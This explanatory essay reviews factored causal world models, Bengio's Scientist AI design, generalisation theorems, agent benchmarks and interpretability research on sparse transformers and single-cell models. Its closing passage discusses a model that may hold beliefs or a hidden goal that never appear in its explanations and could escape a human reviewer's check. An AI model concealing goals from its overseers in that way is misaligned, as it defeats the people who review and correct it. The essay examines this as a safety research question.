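In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also planned to start more simply, by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to propose explanations and estimate the risks of a request. They would train the full system from scratch. In September 2026, when Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the work, LawZero (2026) still described Scientist AI as under development. BetaKit reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that part of the money will go towards computing infrastructure in Canada.

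### When the world model is wrong

Training the inference machine on more simulations brings its answers closer to what the world model implies, but doesn't correct errors in the world model. Suppose a learner observed the lawn during a wet spell and puts the chance of rain at 30% instead of 20%. If its other mechanisms are right, its world model implies a 44% chance that it rained, given that the grass is wet, while the true figure is 31%. With unlimited simulated training data, the inference machine would converge to 44%.

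Averaging over theories reduces the problem if some of the plausible theories are nearly right. The 2026 paper requires the set of possible programs to include a correct one, and argues that programs of unlimited length can express any known scientific model. That is reasonable, but it doesn't ensure that a learner will find the correct program, or assign it much probability when data is limited.

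Planning can magnify a world model's errors, because the harder a planner searches, the more likely it is to find a plan whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth nothing, and the model's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 3.2. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called such overestimated plans "false treasures" and hoped that a proper treatment of uncertainty would reduce them.

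They also acknowledge that methods with an explicit world model dominate in games and simulators, where the model comes with the task, but have generally been less successful where the system has to learn the model. They suggest that the learned models may not have been rich enough, and that efficient methods for inference with hidden variables came late. The Go example has a serious weakness here, because the rules of Go are compact and exactly right, and AlphaGo didn't have to discover them.

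MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, is a partial exception. It learned its own model of Go and played about as well as AlphaZero, a program that was given the rules. But its model was a neural network that predicted only what the planner needed, such as the likely winner. MuZero shows that a system can learn a model good enough for planning at a very high level, but not that the model should be compact or causal.

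### How the inference machine affects the world model

The two parts can't be fully independent, even in the 2025 design. To score a theory, the system needs the probability the theory assigns to the data, which means summing over everything the data leave out. This is a hard inference problem, so the system has to rely on the inference machine, whose mistakes can make it reject a good theory. For example, if a theory assigns the data ten times the probability its rival does, but the inference machine underestimates that probability by a factor of 100, the theory will score only a tenth as high as its rival.

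Bengio and colleagues see an advantage in this. The equations of quantum physics are more general than the rules of chemistry, but they take too much computation to use on large molecules. A system with limited computing power would therefore come to favor chemical theories for those molecules, as people do. This is a sensible way to choose theories for practical use, but it makes the posterior depend on how easily the inference machine can use a theory, and not only on the evidence and the prior.

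Amortised inference has another drawback for factored models. When the gardener shuts off the water, one mechanism in the world model changes, and the correct chance of rain, given wet grass, rises from 31% to 71%. A network trained before the change will still output 31% until someone retrains it. Its weights mix together the effects of all the mechanisms, so a local change in the world model can require changes throughout the inference machine.

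One solution is to include a description of the current mechanisms in the network's input and train it on many versions of the lawn. TabPFN does something similar with data, since it trains on millions of causal models and then takes a new table as input each time. The 2025 design could do this with theories instead of data. But learning inference for a whole family of worlds is harder than learning it for one, and the network may still fail on a world unlike those in its training. Extra search when a question is asked can help, as it does in Go.

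### Whether one network can do both jobs

Overfitting is one reason for Bengio and Hu's concern about language models, but it is a weaker reason than it first sounds, because large networks often generalise well even when they have enough parameters to memorise their training data. Bengio and Hu refer to a network's effective capacity, which can be much smaller than its number of parameters. A large network could therefore learn a fairly compact world model without anyone building a separate one.

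A single network can also practice on more than the text people have written. Developers now train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and the models have become much better at both subjects since 2023. This training resembles what Bengio and Hu wanted for a separate inference machine, but it works less well for questions without a reliable checker. A good world model could check those answers, but only if developers can train one.

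Separating the world model from the inference machine also makes errors easier to diagnose. If a separated system gives a wrong answer, its developers can run a slow, careful search on the world model. If the search gives the right answer, the inference machine needs more training. If it gives the same wrong answer, the world model needs better data. A single network has no independent world model to search, so it is harder to tell missing knowledge from bad reasoning. The 2026 design loses part of this advantage because the Predictor evaluates the same statements that the Explainer proposes. Developers could still check its answers for consistency, but consistent answers can be wrong.

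## Whether factored models generalise better

Factoring a world model improves generalisation a lot when familiar situations are combined in new ways, somewhat when a mechanism changes, and hardly at all when a variable takes a value that never appeared in the training data.

Suppose a child plays with two toy cars, one red and one blue, on separate tracks. Each car has a throttle with ten settings, and at setting n it moves n centimetres per time step. The child always keeps the two throttles within one setting of each other, so the training data contain only 28 of the 100 possible combinations of settings.

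A factored model has one mechanism per car, with that car's throttle as its only parent. If the red throttle is set to 9 and the blue one to 2, the combination is new, but the training data included a red throttle of 9 and a blue throttle of 2, so both mechanisms predict correctly. A monolithic network might also get this right, but its training data don't guarantee that it will. For example, it could have learned to predict the red car's movement from the average of the two throttles. This prediction is never wrong by more than half a centimetre in training, but at 9 and 2 it is 5.5 centimetres instead of 9.

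However, the factored model needs the right parents, and it couldn't have learned them if the two throttles had always changed together, as the two office servers did.

Next, suppose the red car's battery weakens, halving the car's speed. The factored model keeps predicting 9 centimetres until it gets data on the slower car. It then has to relearn only one mechanism, although causal models don't always adapt fastest.

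Predicting the effect of a new value is harder still. Suppose someone adds an eleventh setting. The existing data fit both the rule that a car moves n centimetres at setting n and the rule that it does so only up to a maximum of 10 centimetres. Under both rules, the setting is the only parent of the distance moved, so factoring gives no reason to prefer either. A prior for short rules favours the one without a maximum, but that rule may be wrong because real motors have limits.

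Whether a change counts as a new value or a changed mechanism depends on the choice of variables. If battery charge is a variable and the battery was always full in training, a weak battery is a new value of that variable rather than a changed mechanism.

Reuse also becomes harder when the factors interact. If the cars share a track and can collide, each car's movement depends on both throttles, so the 72 missing combinations are new inputs for the mechanisms.

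### When the pieces cover a new combination

In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a theorem about generating images from text. In their example, a model may never have seen a peacock eating rice, but it may have seen peacocks, and it may have seen chickens eating rice. If it represents both birds as having beaks, it can combine the peacock's tail with the way a chicken's beak picks up rice.

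In their setting, the text d chooses high-level concepts such as "peacock". These influence lower-level variables such as the beak, which in turn influence the image. Each variable below the top level has a mechanism that sets it from its parents and independent noise. The theorem says that a new combination d is within reach if, for every hidden variable z, there is some training combination d̃ such that

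possible values of z's parents under d ⊆ possible values of z's parents under d̃

The training combination can be different for each variable, so chickens can cover the beak and peacocks the tail. The theorem assumes that the mechanisms stay the same and that the model matches the true distribution on the training combinations. It allows parents to interact in any way, whereas some earlier theorems required the effects of different concepts to be additive.

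Kong and colleagues interpret the theorem to mean that models with sparser graphs should transfer more readily. The theorem doesn't state this, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose a model is trained on 20 scenes with random yes-or-no features. The chance that the scenes include the particular combination of parent values a mechanism needs is 99.7% if it has two parents, 47% if it has five and 2% if it has ten.

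The model also has to find the hidden variables. Kong and colleagues prove that this is possible under further conditions:

- The image preserves all the information in the hidden variables.
- The probability densities are smooth.
- Variables at the same level don't influence each other directly.
- The level above varies enough. For a level with five variables, it has to take at least 11 suitably different values.

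They acknowledge that the third condition may be restrictive. For example, it would rule out a beak and a grain of rice that are at the same level and push against each other.

HierDiff, a fine-tuned version of the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5, was built to test the approach. It uses the whole prompt in the early steps of generation and gradually switches to three descriptions of local details. A penalty discourages overlap between the parts of the image that the network associates with each description. On 1,065 prompts that each describe several objects, HierDiff scored 79.3, compared with 74.9 for the best similar model and 63.2 for the original Stable Diffusion v1.5.

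This is weak evidence for the theorem. Overlap in an image is only a rough stand-in for links in a causal graph. Removing the penalty lowered the scores for global properties and for a miscellaneous category by two to three points, but slightly raised the scores for objects and for the relations between them. The prompts also weren't chosen to exclude combinations that Stable Diffusion had already seen.

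### What robustness implies about causal knowledge

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with a wide range of changes must have learned a causal model. The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's decisions.

The lawn shows how. Suppose an agent bets on whether the grass is wet and wins a point if it is right. Someone then dries the grass with probability p, and the agent knows p. If the grass would otherwise be wet with probability w, the best bet changes from "wet" to "dry" when (1 − p) · w falls below one half. An observer who sees where the bet changes can therefore work out w:

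| Other change to the lawn | Bet changes at p | Implied chance of wet grass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 64% |
| Someone makes it rain | 50% | 100% |
| Someone prevents rain | 9.1% | 55% |

The last two rows show that rain affects the grass, and by how much. With enough changes of this kind, the observer can recover the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. The result depends on several assumptions:

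- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of those variables.
- The agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it can't observe. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a value or flipping it.
- The variables include all common causes, and each has a finite number of values.

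The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, in which changes to a variable happen never to affect the expected payoff.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model. For small losses, the model's error grows in proportion to the agent's loss, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction on 1,000 random simulated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

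The required range of changes is very large, so an agent that copes with ten kinds of weather may not have a complete causal model. The first assumption also rules out most uses of a world model, because a robot's actions usually change the state that determines its reward. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses this case.

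More importantly for factoring, the theorem concerns the information in the agent's decisions, not how the agent stores it. The betting agent could use a causal graph, a monolithic network or an enormous list of answers. If a large general model became robust enough, the theorem would imply that it had learned causal relationships without anyone building them in. The theorem is therefore a good argument that robust agents need causal knowledge, but not that they need separate modules.

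### Whether training finds the right modules

Even when the world consists of separate mechanisms, a modular network's modules may not match them. Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie tested this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022). They generated artificial data from known rules, with different rules for different examples, so they could check whether each module had specialised in one rule.

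One study compared a monolithic network with several modular ones. Some modular networks had to learn which module to use for each example, while another was given the correct assignment. The network given the correct assignment did best, and its advantage was larger when there were more rules. The networks that had to learn the assignment gained much less, because they tended to leave some modules unused or to mix several rules in one module.

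Modules are unlikely to specialise by luck. If each of four rules were assigned at random to one of four modules, every rule would get its own module 9% of the time. With eight rules and eight modules, this would happen only 0.24% of the time. Training does better than chance, but it can still end in module collapse.

So modular networks can have an advantage in a modular world, but ordinary training may fail to find the right modules. This suggests that some of the disappointing results for modular networks come more from the training method than from the architecture. COMET's warm start was a response to the same problem. But if a designer has to supply the correct assignment, the model is being given much of what it was supposed to learn.

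### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Monolithic networks have a similar problem, because they can predict very well without learning the mechanism. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary motion. The transformer predicted the planets' paths accurately, so the researchers asked whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics.

The researchers tested this with an "inductive bias probe", which gives a trained network a small amount of data on a new task and looks at how it extrapolates. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn to predict the force on a planet, because force is central to that theory. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the force law implied by the network's predictions, and the resulting law was nonsensical.

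Predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing about forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network given part of an ellipse can continue it. Knowing the forces matters when conditions change. For example, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would escape from the solar system if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, which can't be inferred from the shape of the old orbit alone.

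Vafa and colleagues also found that models that scored better on such probes performed better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the same underlying world model. This supports the claim that learning the right mechanism helps generalisation, but not the claim that the mechanism has to occupy a separate module.

The experiment shows that accurate prediction isn't enough evidence of a correct mechanism, but it doesn't show that transformers can't learn one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the transformer, which was about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2, failed even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and treats the reason as an open question. If it failed because of how it represents positions or uses past observations, changing those might help more than dividing the network into modules.

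Posner and colleagues discuss a less artificial case from biology, Geneformer and scGPT, which are large models trained on measurements of single cells. One study found that their attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate others. Another found that models of this kind didn't yet outperform simpler methods at predicting the effects of perturbing a gene. Perturbing a gene is an intervention, so a model that has learned only correlations may well predict its effects badly.

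### New goals in familiar environments

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests new combinations more directly. It trains world models on recordings of an expert doing one task, then uses the same models to plan for a different goal under the same physics. Statistical checks confirm that each part of the state and each action stays within its training range, while many of the combinations are rare or missing in the training data.

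In one environment, an expert pushes a T-shaped block into position. When the pusher is far from the block, the expert nearly always moves it towards the block. A model can therefore predict the next state well from the current state alone, without using the action it is given. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, such a model can have zero training error. But it is useless for planning, because a planner has to compare the outcomes of different actions.

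Nam and colleagues tested for this shortcut by changing the action while keeping the state fixed. In all four environments, the model's internal predictions changed less when the expert's behaviour was most predictable. This is consistent with the shortcut, although a smaller change isn't necessarily wrong.

Some of the models received images, and others received the true state directly, including positions and angles. The table gives the share of successful plans for two models with similar predictors, averaged over three training runs or evaluations with different random seeds:

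| Task | Given the true state | Given images |
|---|---|---|
| **Block** | | |
| Training task: push it into position | 93% | 85% |
| Move around it without touching it | 100% | 27% |
| Push it into a different position | 71% | 46% |
| Push it away from the usual goal | 81% | 57% |
| **Peg** | | |
| Training task: insert it | 74% | 27% |
| Move around without touching it | 92% | 28% |
| Pull it out | 17% | 6% |
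| **Cube** | | |
| Training task: pick it up and place it | 30% | 31% |
| Move the arm without the cube | 95% | 7% |
| Grip the cube diagonally | 19% | 27% |

When the robot was given the true state instead of images, it had no difficulty with new goals that only required it to move freely. Success fell when it had to handle an object in a new way, most sharply when it had to pull out the peg. Poor vision probably explains some of the failures with images, but it can't explain this drop.

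The prediction errors look even worse, but they are harder to interpret. When the block had to go into a different position, the error of the model with the true state was 476 times higher than on the training task, but it rose only from 0.000005 to about 0.002. When the arm moved without the cube, the error rose 14-fold, yet planning succeeded far more often than on the training task. Planning can still succeed despite some error if many different routes lead to the goal.

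Nam and colleagues also prove when factoring would solve the problem. They allow each mechanism to change between regimes such as free movement and contact. Suppose that a model has learned the right mechanisms for each regime, that it can tell which regime applies, and that each mechanism's parents stay within the range of joint values seen in training. Its total error on any new combination is then at most

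√(ε₁² + … + ε_K²)

where εₖ is the largest error of mechanism k on the inputs covered by training. With nine mechanisms that are each wrong by at most 0.1, the total error is at most 0.3, however unfamiliar the overall scene is.

Kong and colleagues' theorem has the same requirement, and it explains why contact is difficult. When a gripper holds a cube diagonally, the gripper's angle and the cube's position may each be familiar, but the contact mechanism depends on both at once. That combination may be new to the mechanism, as it was for the cars on a shared track, so a factored model would have no guarantee of generalising there either.

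None of the models in *AnyGoal* is explicitly factored, so the results show a weakness of current monolithic models but not that factored ones would do better. The training objective can make a large difference. One image-based model used almost the same network as the one in the table, but it was also trained to infer each action from successive images. It succeeded 85% of the time at moving around the block, compared with 27% for the model in the table.

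### How much intervention data is needed

An agent's own actions can break up misleading correlations if it tries enough of them. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (forthcoming, 2027), Song and Cai estimate how many are needed for language-model agents that work with several connected services. For example, a shopping assistant that uses a payment service and a shipping service has to know whether changing a payment will affect a delivery.

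Their system, Causal Compose, keeps a separate model of each service and looks for causal links between them. It adds a link from one service to another after seeing an action on the first followed by a matching response in the second. Let q be the chance that a trial really includes the relevant action, and r the chance that the system detects the response. To find all the true links with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

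trials per link ≥ ln(number of true links / δ) / (q · r)

For 20 links and a 5% risk of missing any, with q at 50% and r at 80%, this gives 15 trials per link. Rare actions increase this number much more than extra links do. Doubling the number of links raises it only to 17, but if the relevant action occurs in just 5% of trials, it rises to 150.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and covers only missed links. The theorem's rule adds a link after a single matching response, so coincidences can create false links. Suppose 70 ordered pairs among ten services have no link. If a coincidence occurs in 1% of trials, 15 trials per pair add about 10 false links, and 150 trials add about 55. A practical system therefore has to require repeated evidence before adding a link, which raises the number of trials it needs.

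In a simulation with a hidden common cause, the squared error of a model trained on observations rose from 0.04 to 16.3 as the hidden influence grew stronger, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed at 0.04. More interventions also raised the recovered graph's F1 score from 0 to 0.889. F1 combines the share of true links found with the share of proposed links that are true, and a perfect score is 1. Song and Cai don't report how many trials this took.

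They also tested language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator and on customer service for a shop and an airline. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

| Information given to the agent | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Predictions from observed sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal graph | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
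| Causal Compose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

Causal Compose did best on all three, beating even the agents with the true graph, so its gain can't come only from knowing the right links. It can also check an action's prerequisites before the agent acts and compare the result with its prediction afterwards. Presentation mattered too, since in a separate test, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% for agents with the true graph, without changing the graph.

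The household test had only 134 tasks, and Song and Cai warn against treating results without confidence intervals as precise rankings. The results suggest that causal information can help a language-model agent, but that how the agent uses the information may matter as much as whether it is correct.

### What general models do without explicit factoring

Richens and Everitt pointed out in 2024 that recent agents could adapt to a wide range of environments and tasks without explicitly learning causal models or reasoning with them. This counts against the claim that only an explicitly factored model can adapt to new conditions.

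ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests general models on small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. The benchmark is harder and broader than most tests of factored models, which often use a few objects and changes that suit the method.

Even a high score on such games would be weak evidence of what happens inside a model. The model may have learned reusable mechanisms that have no obvious location in its weights. It may work out the rules of each game in words and apply them, which would be a kind of explicit factoring that nobody built into the network. It may also recognise similarities to games in its training data, or try many actions and remember which ones worked. All of these could produce the same score, just as Kepler's ellipses and Newton's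 law can both predict an orbit.

The score can also depend on how the test presents information, as it did for Song and Cai's agents. It is also unclear which kind of generalisation the games require. Their rules are new, but they may combine familiar ideas such as walls, keys and moving objects. Without knowing the training data, outsiders can't tell how much of a model's success comes from combining familiar mechanisms in new ways rather than learning new ones. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't resolve this either, because the player's actions change the state of the game and the games cover only a small range of possible changes.

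A more informative test would change one rule in the middle of a game and have the model predict what several objects will do next. If it has learned separate mechanisms, a few observations should change its predictions only for the affected objects. A model that relies on overall resemblance to earlier games would be more likely to change unrelated predictions too. Researchers could compare the model's results with those of a monolithic network and an explicitly factored one trained on the same data.

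Such a comparison would also measure how much experience each model needs. PoE-World needed only short demonstrations, though it relied on a pretrained language model. Needing fewer trials would be a substantial advantage for a robot that can break things while it learns, even if a large general model could eventually reach the same accuracy.

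## Whether explicit mechanisms make a model easier to understand

A person who can read a world model's rules can find a wrong one and correct it without retraining the rest. Suppose a learned model of a platform game has this rule for landing after a fall:

health lost = max(0, squares fallen − 3)

The formula shows that only the distance fallen affects the damage, so the player's score and costume make no difference in any state of the game.

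Suppose a player with 4 points of health falls 8 squares. The model predicts death, but in the recording the player survives with 2 points. A developer can trace the predicted death back to the landing rule, which took off 5 points. The distance and the rule for dying were both right, so the mistake is in the landing rule. The recording shows that the player was wearing padded boots, which the rule ignores.

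She adds the boots as a second input and subtracts 3 from the damage whenever the player wears them. The rule now gives 2 points of damage, as in the recording. But boots that cut the damage by 60% would also give 2, so this one fall can't show which correction is right. A fall of 13 squares could, because subtracting 3 would give 7 points of damage and cutting 60% would give 4.

Finally, she replays 10,000 recorded steps through the old and new models, predicting one step at a time. If 40 of the steps are landings in boots from more than 3 squares up, exactly those 40 predictions should change. Predictions over many steps can change more widely even if the correction has no side effects, because a player who survives goes on to collect coins and open doors.

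With a monolithic network, the developer could continue training on landings in boots. But the same weights produce every other prediction, so the extra training might also change its predictions of how the enemies move. Replaying the recording would reveal such changes only in the situations it contains. If the game has 20 other yes-or-no features, she would have to change the costume in about a million states to be sure that it doesn't affect the network's predictions.

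Learned neural models can sometimes offer similar edits, as with the DIDS parameter that affected a spring and left the other particle alone.

The advantage depends on how separate the rules are. PoE-World learned its programs' weights together, so one program may be compensating for a fault in another. Correcting the faulty program would then expose an error in the one that compensated for it.

### Interpreting a network after training

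The alternative is to train a network only to predict, then look for mechanisms inside it. This sometimes works. Posner and colleagues cite studies in which researchers found features inside protein models that correspond to binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to other molecules.

Reading causal mechanisms from a trained model has worked less well for Geneformer and scGPT, which are transformers trained on data from single cells. Biologists have used the models' attention weights between genes as a map of which genes regulate which. But two genes can be active in the same cells without either influencing the other, for example because a third gene switches on both.

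In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared attention weights with experiments that turn down one gene and record which others change. The score measures how well a method ranks the genes that changed above those that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Geneformer's attention weights scored 0.704, and a simple correlation between two genes' activity scored 0.703.

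Three basic statistics about each candidate gene, such as how much its activity normally varies, together scored 0.895. They contain no information about which gene the experimenters turned down, so they probably work because some genes react to almost any disturbance. Adding the attention weights didn't improve the score.

Kendiukhov also switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. Removing the 50 heads that best matched a catalogue of known regulatory links lowered the score only to 0.701, a drop that could be due to chance. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, which was a statistically significant drop. Calling the 50 matched heads the model's regulatory circuit would therefore greatly overstate their role.

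Geneformer may still have learned something about regulation. Attention in its later layers matches known regulatory links better than chance, and other parts of the network may contain more. In a second cell type, attention clearly beat correlation, though it still added nothing useful to the basic statistics. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study lacks a decisive positive control, a realistic case in which the same tests recover regulation that biologists have already established. Limitations of the tests could partly explain the negative result, but it is still a good reason not to interpret attention weights as causal links.

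Posner and colleagues object more generally that such research interprets the model rather than the world. If a network has learned co-expression, or can continue an orbit without using Newton's law, even a perfect analysis will find only what the network learned. This would disappoint a biologist, but someone who wants to know whether a model is safe to use needs this information. Explicit rules have the same limitation, since the original landing rule was perfectly readable but wrong about the game.

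### Training transformers to be sparse

Developers can also train a network to be easier to analyse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually increasing the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

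They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest internal parts that could still do the task while all the others were held at their average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

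The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. The circuit averages a bracket signal over all the text so far and tests whether the average is high enough, which is less reliable than counting the brackets that are still open. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. For example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10.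 The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

This result is more convincing than the circuits' small size, because the researchers used what they had read to predict a mistake. It also shows that a model can get most answers right with a mechanism that differs from the real rule.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had both simpler circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues still find it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

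They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one, training the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, and they call these results preliminary.

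In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made only the attention sparse, which takes far less compute. They added SPARTAN's on-off switches to existing language models and trained the models to use as few attention connections as possible while keeping the prediction error close to a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and OLMo, a model with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44%. In a 64-token passage, GPT-2 had fewer than ten active connections per head on average.

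A small model that adds two-digit numbers shows why sparsity can make a model easier to understand. The ordinary version spread information about every digit across all positions. The sparse version first combined the two digits it had to add, then used the carry only when there was one. GPT-2 showed a similar effect on a task that involved copying a sequence of letters. It took 61 attention heads to explain 90% of the original model's preference for the right answer, compared with nine in the sparse version.

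The prediction errors rose from 3.48 to a target of 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to a target of 2.29 for OLMo. Since these are average negative log probabilities, GPT-2 typically gave the correct next token about 2% less probability than before, and OLMo about 4% less. OLMo largely kept its performance on a range of standard tests.

| | Sparse weights | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | New model | Existing model |
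| Largest scale | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 7 billion parameters |
| Simpler circuits | About 16 times smaller | 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads, 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections |
| Cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | About 2% to 4% less probability for the correct token |

The method that needs less computation also explains less. Sparse attention shows which words influence which, but the layers that process each word between attention steps remain dense. To describe what the connections carry, Draye and colleagues had to train a second network that approximates those layers. They did this only for GPT-2 because doing it for OLMo would have taken too much computation. They warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour.

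### When small rules are still hard to read

Without its names, the original landing rule becomes z₄ := max(0, z₉ − 3). It has the same single parent and makes the same predictions, but a reader can't tell that it concerns falling. Learned variables usually come without names, so someone has to work out what each one means, for example by changing it and redrawing the image, as Lei and colleagues did with VCD's particles.

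The resulting name is a hypothesis, which may fit the cases someone checked and fail elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes in their circuits kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others didn't. Some signals also carry information in their strength. Calling the bracket signal a "nested list detector", for example, would hide why it fails on long lists.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have understandable individual roles, far more than in dense models. This is encouraging, but understanding individual weights doesn't explain how thousands of them work together.

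A large number of rules also makes a model harder to understand. A reader can trace one prediction of PoE-World's model without reading all 4,000 lines, because only the variables upstream of it matter. But if every variable has three parents, a prediction five steps ahead can depend on 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 earlier values.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about one researcher-day on each. At that rate, 1,000 circuits would take one person about four years. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think people may need automated tools to understand them. Those tools could also make mistakes. Gao and colleagues accept that some complex behaviour may have no simple description.

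Posner and colleagues propose arranging mechanisms in a hierarchy, with simple ones combining into larger ones. This could help a reader think about a larger mechanism without tracing all its parts, as a mechanic can think about a car's brakes without considering every bolt. It would work only if the larger mechanisms have few inputs and the reader can predict their behavior without knowing their details.

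It is also unclear whether people understand such models better. Gao and colleagues mainly measured circuit size, which they acknowledge doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability. The researchers interpreted the three circuits themselves, so their success doesn't show that an outsider could do the same.

Researchers could test this more fairly by planting an error in an explicit model and in a monolithic one of equal accuracy, then measuring how often outsiders find and fix it. The outsiders should have the best available tools for analysing the monolithic model. They should also have to predict what each model will do in new situations, because an explanation can seem clear and still be wrong. The test needs tasks whose true mechanisms researchers already understand, but Posner and colleagues say current benchmarks don't provide adequate ones.

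### Readable rules beside an opaque network

A person who knows every rule of a game can check a planner's move, for example by simulating a jump and seeing where the player lands. But the rules don't explain why the planner chose that move. If the planner is a large neural network, finding out why it jumped now instead of later may be as hard as finding a mechanism in any other network.

Probabilities are harder to check this way. A person can check an inference network's estimate of the chance of rain given wet grass by simulating many mornings and calculating what fraction of those with wet grass were rainy. But if a heating system shows a combination of symptoms that appears once in a billion simulations, collecting even 100 matching cases would take about 100 billion simulations.

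In the 2026 design for Scientist AI, even the causal programs would cover too many variables for anyone to read as a whole. A person could inspect one mechanism at a time, but the answers would still come from the Predictor, a trained neural network.

With the Explainer, the system can return its hidden statements, such as that the sprinkler ran, along with the answer, so people can read them. Bengio and colleagues argue that these statements aren't just made up afterwards, because their probabilities feed into the answer and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. An argument that looked plausible but didn't support its conclusion would therefore increase the training loss.

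Every probability in the explanation still comes from the opaque network, so the explanation replaces one number with several without showing how the network arrived at any of them. The explanation is useful when the smaller claims are easier to check, as when a water meter shows whether the sprinkler ran.

Bengio and colleagues also concede that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or making a model's answers faithfully reflect its internal beliefs. The design covers beliefs that the model can put into words, but the model's internal activity could in principle contain others that never appear in the Explainer's output.

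They argue that their safety case doesn't need a full solution, because a hidden goal would have to either appear in the statements or distort many safety-related predictions in a coordinated way, which they consider very unlikely. But a person reviewing the system's estimate of a drug's risks could verify every statement in the explanation and still miss a belief that influenced the estimate.
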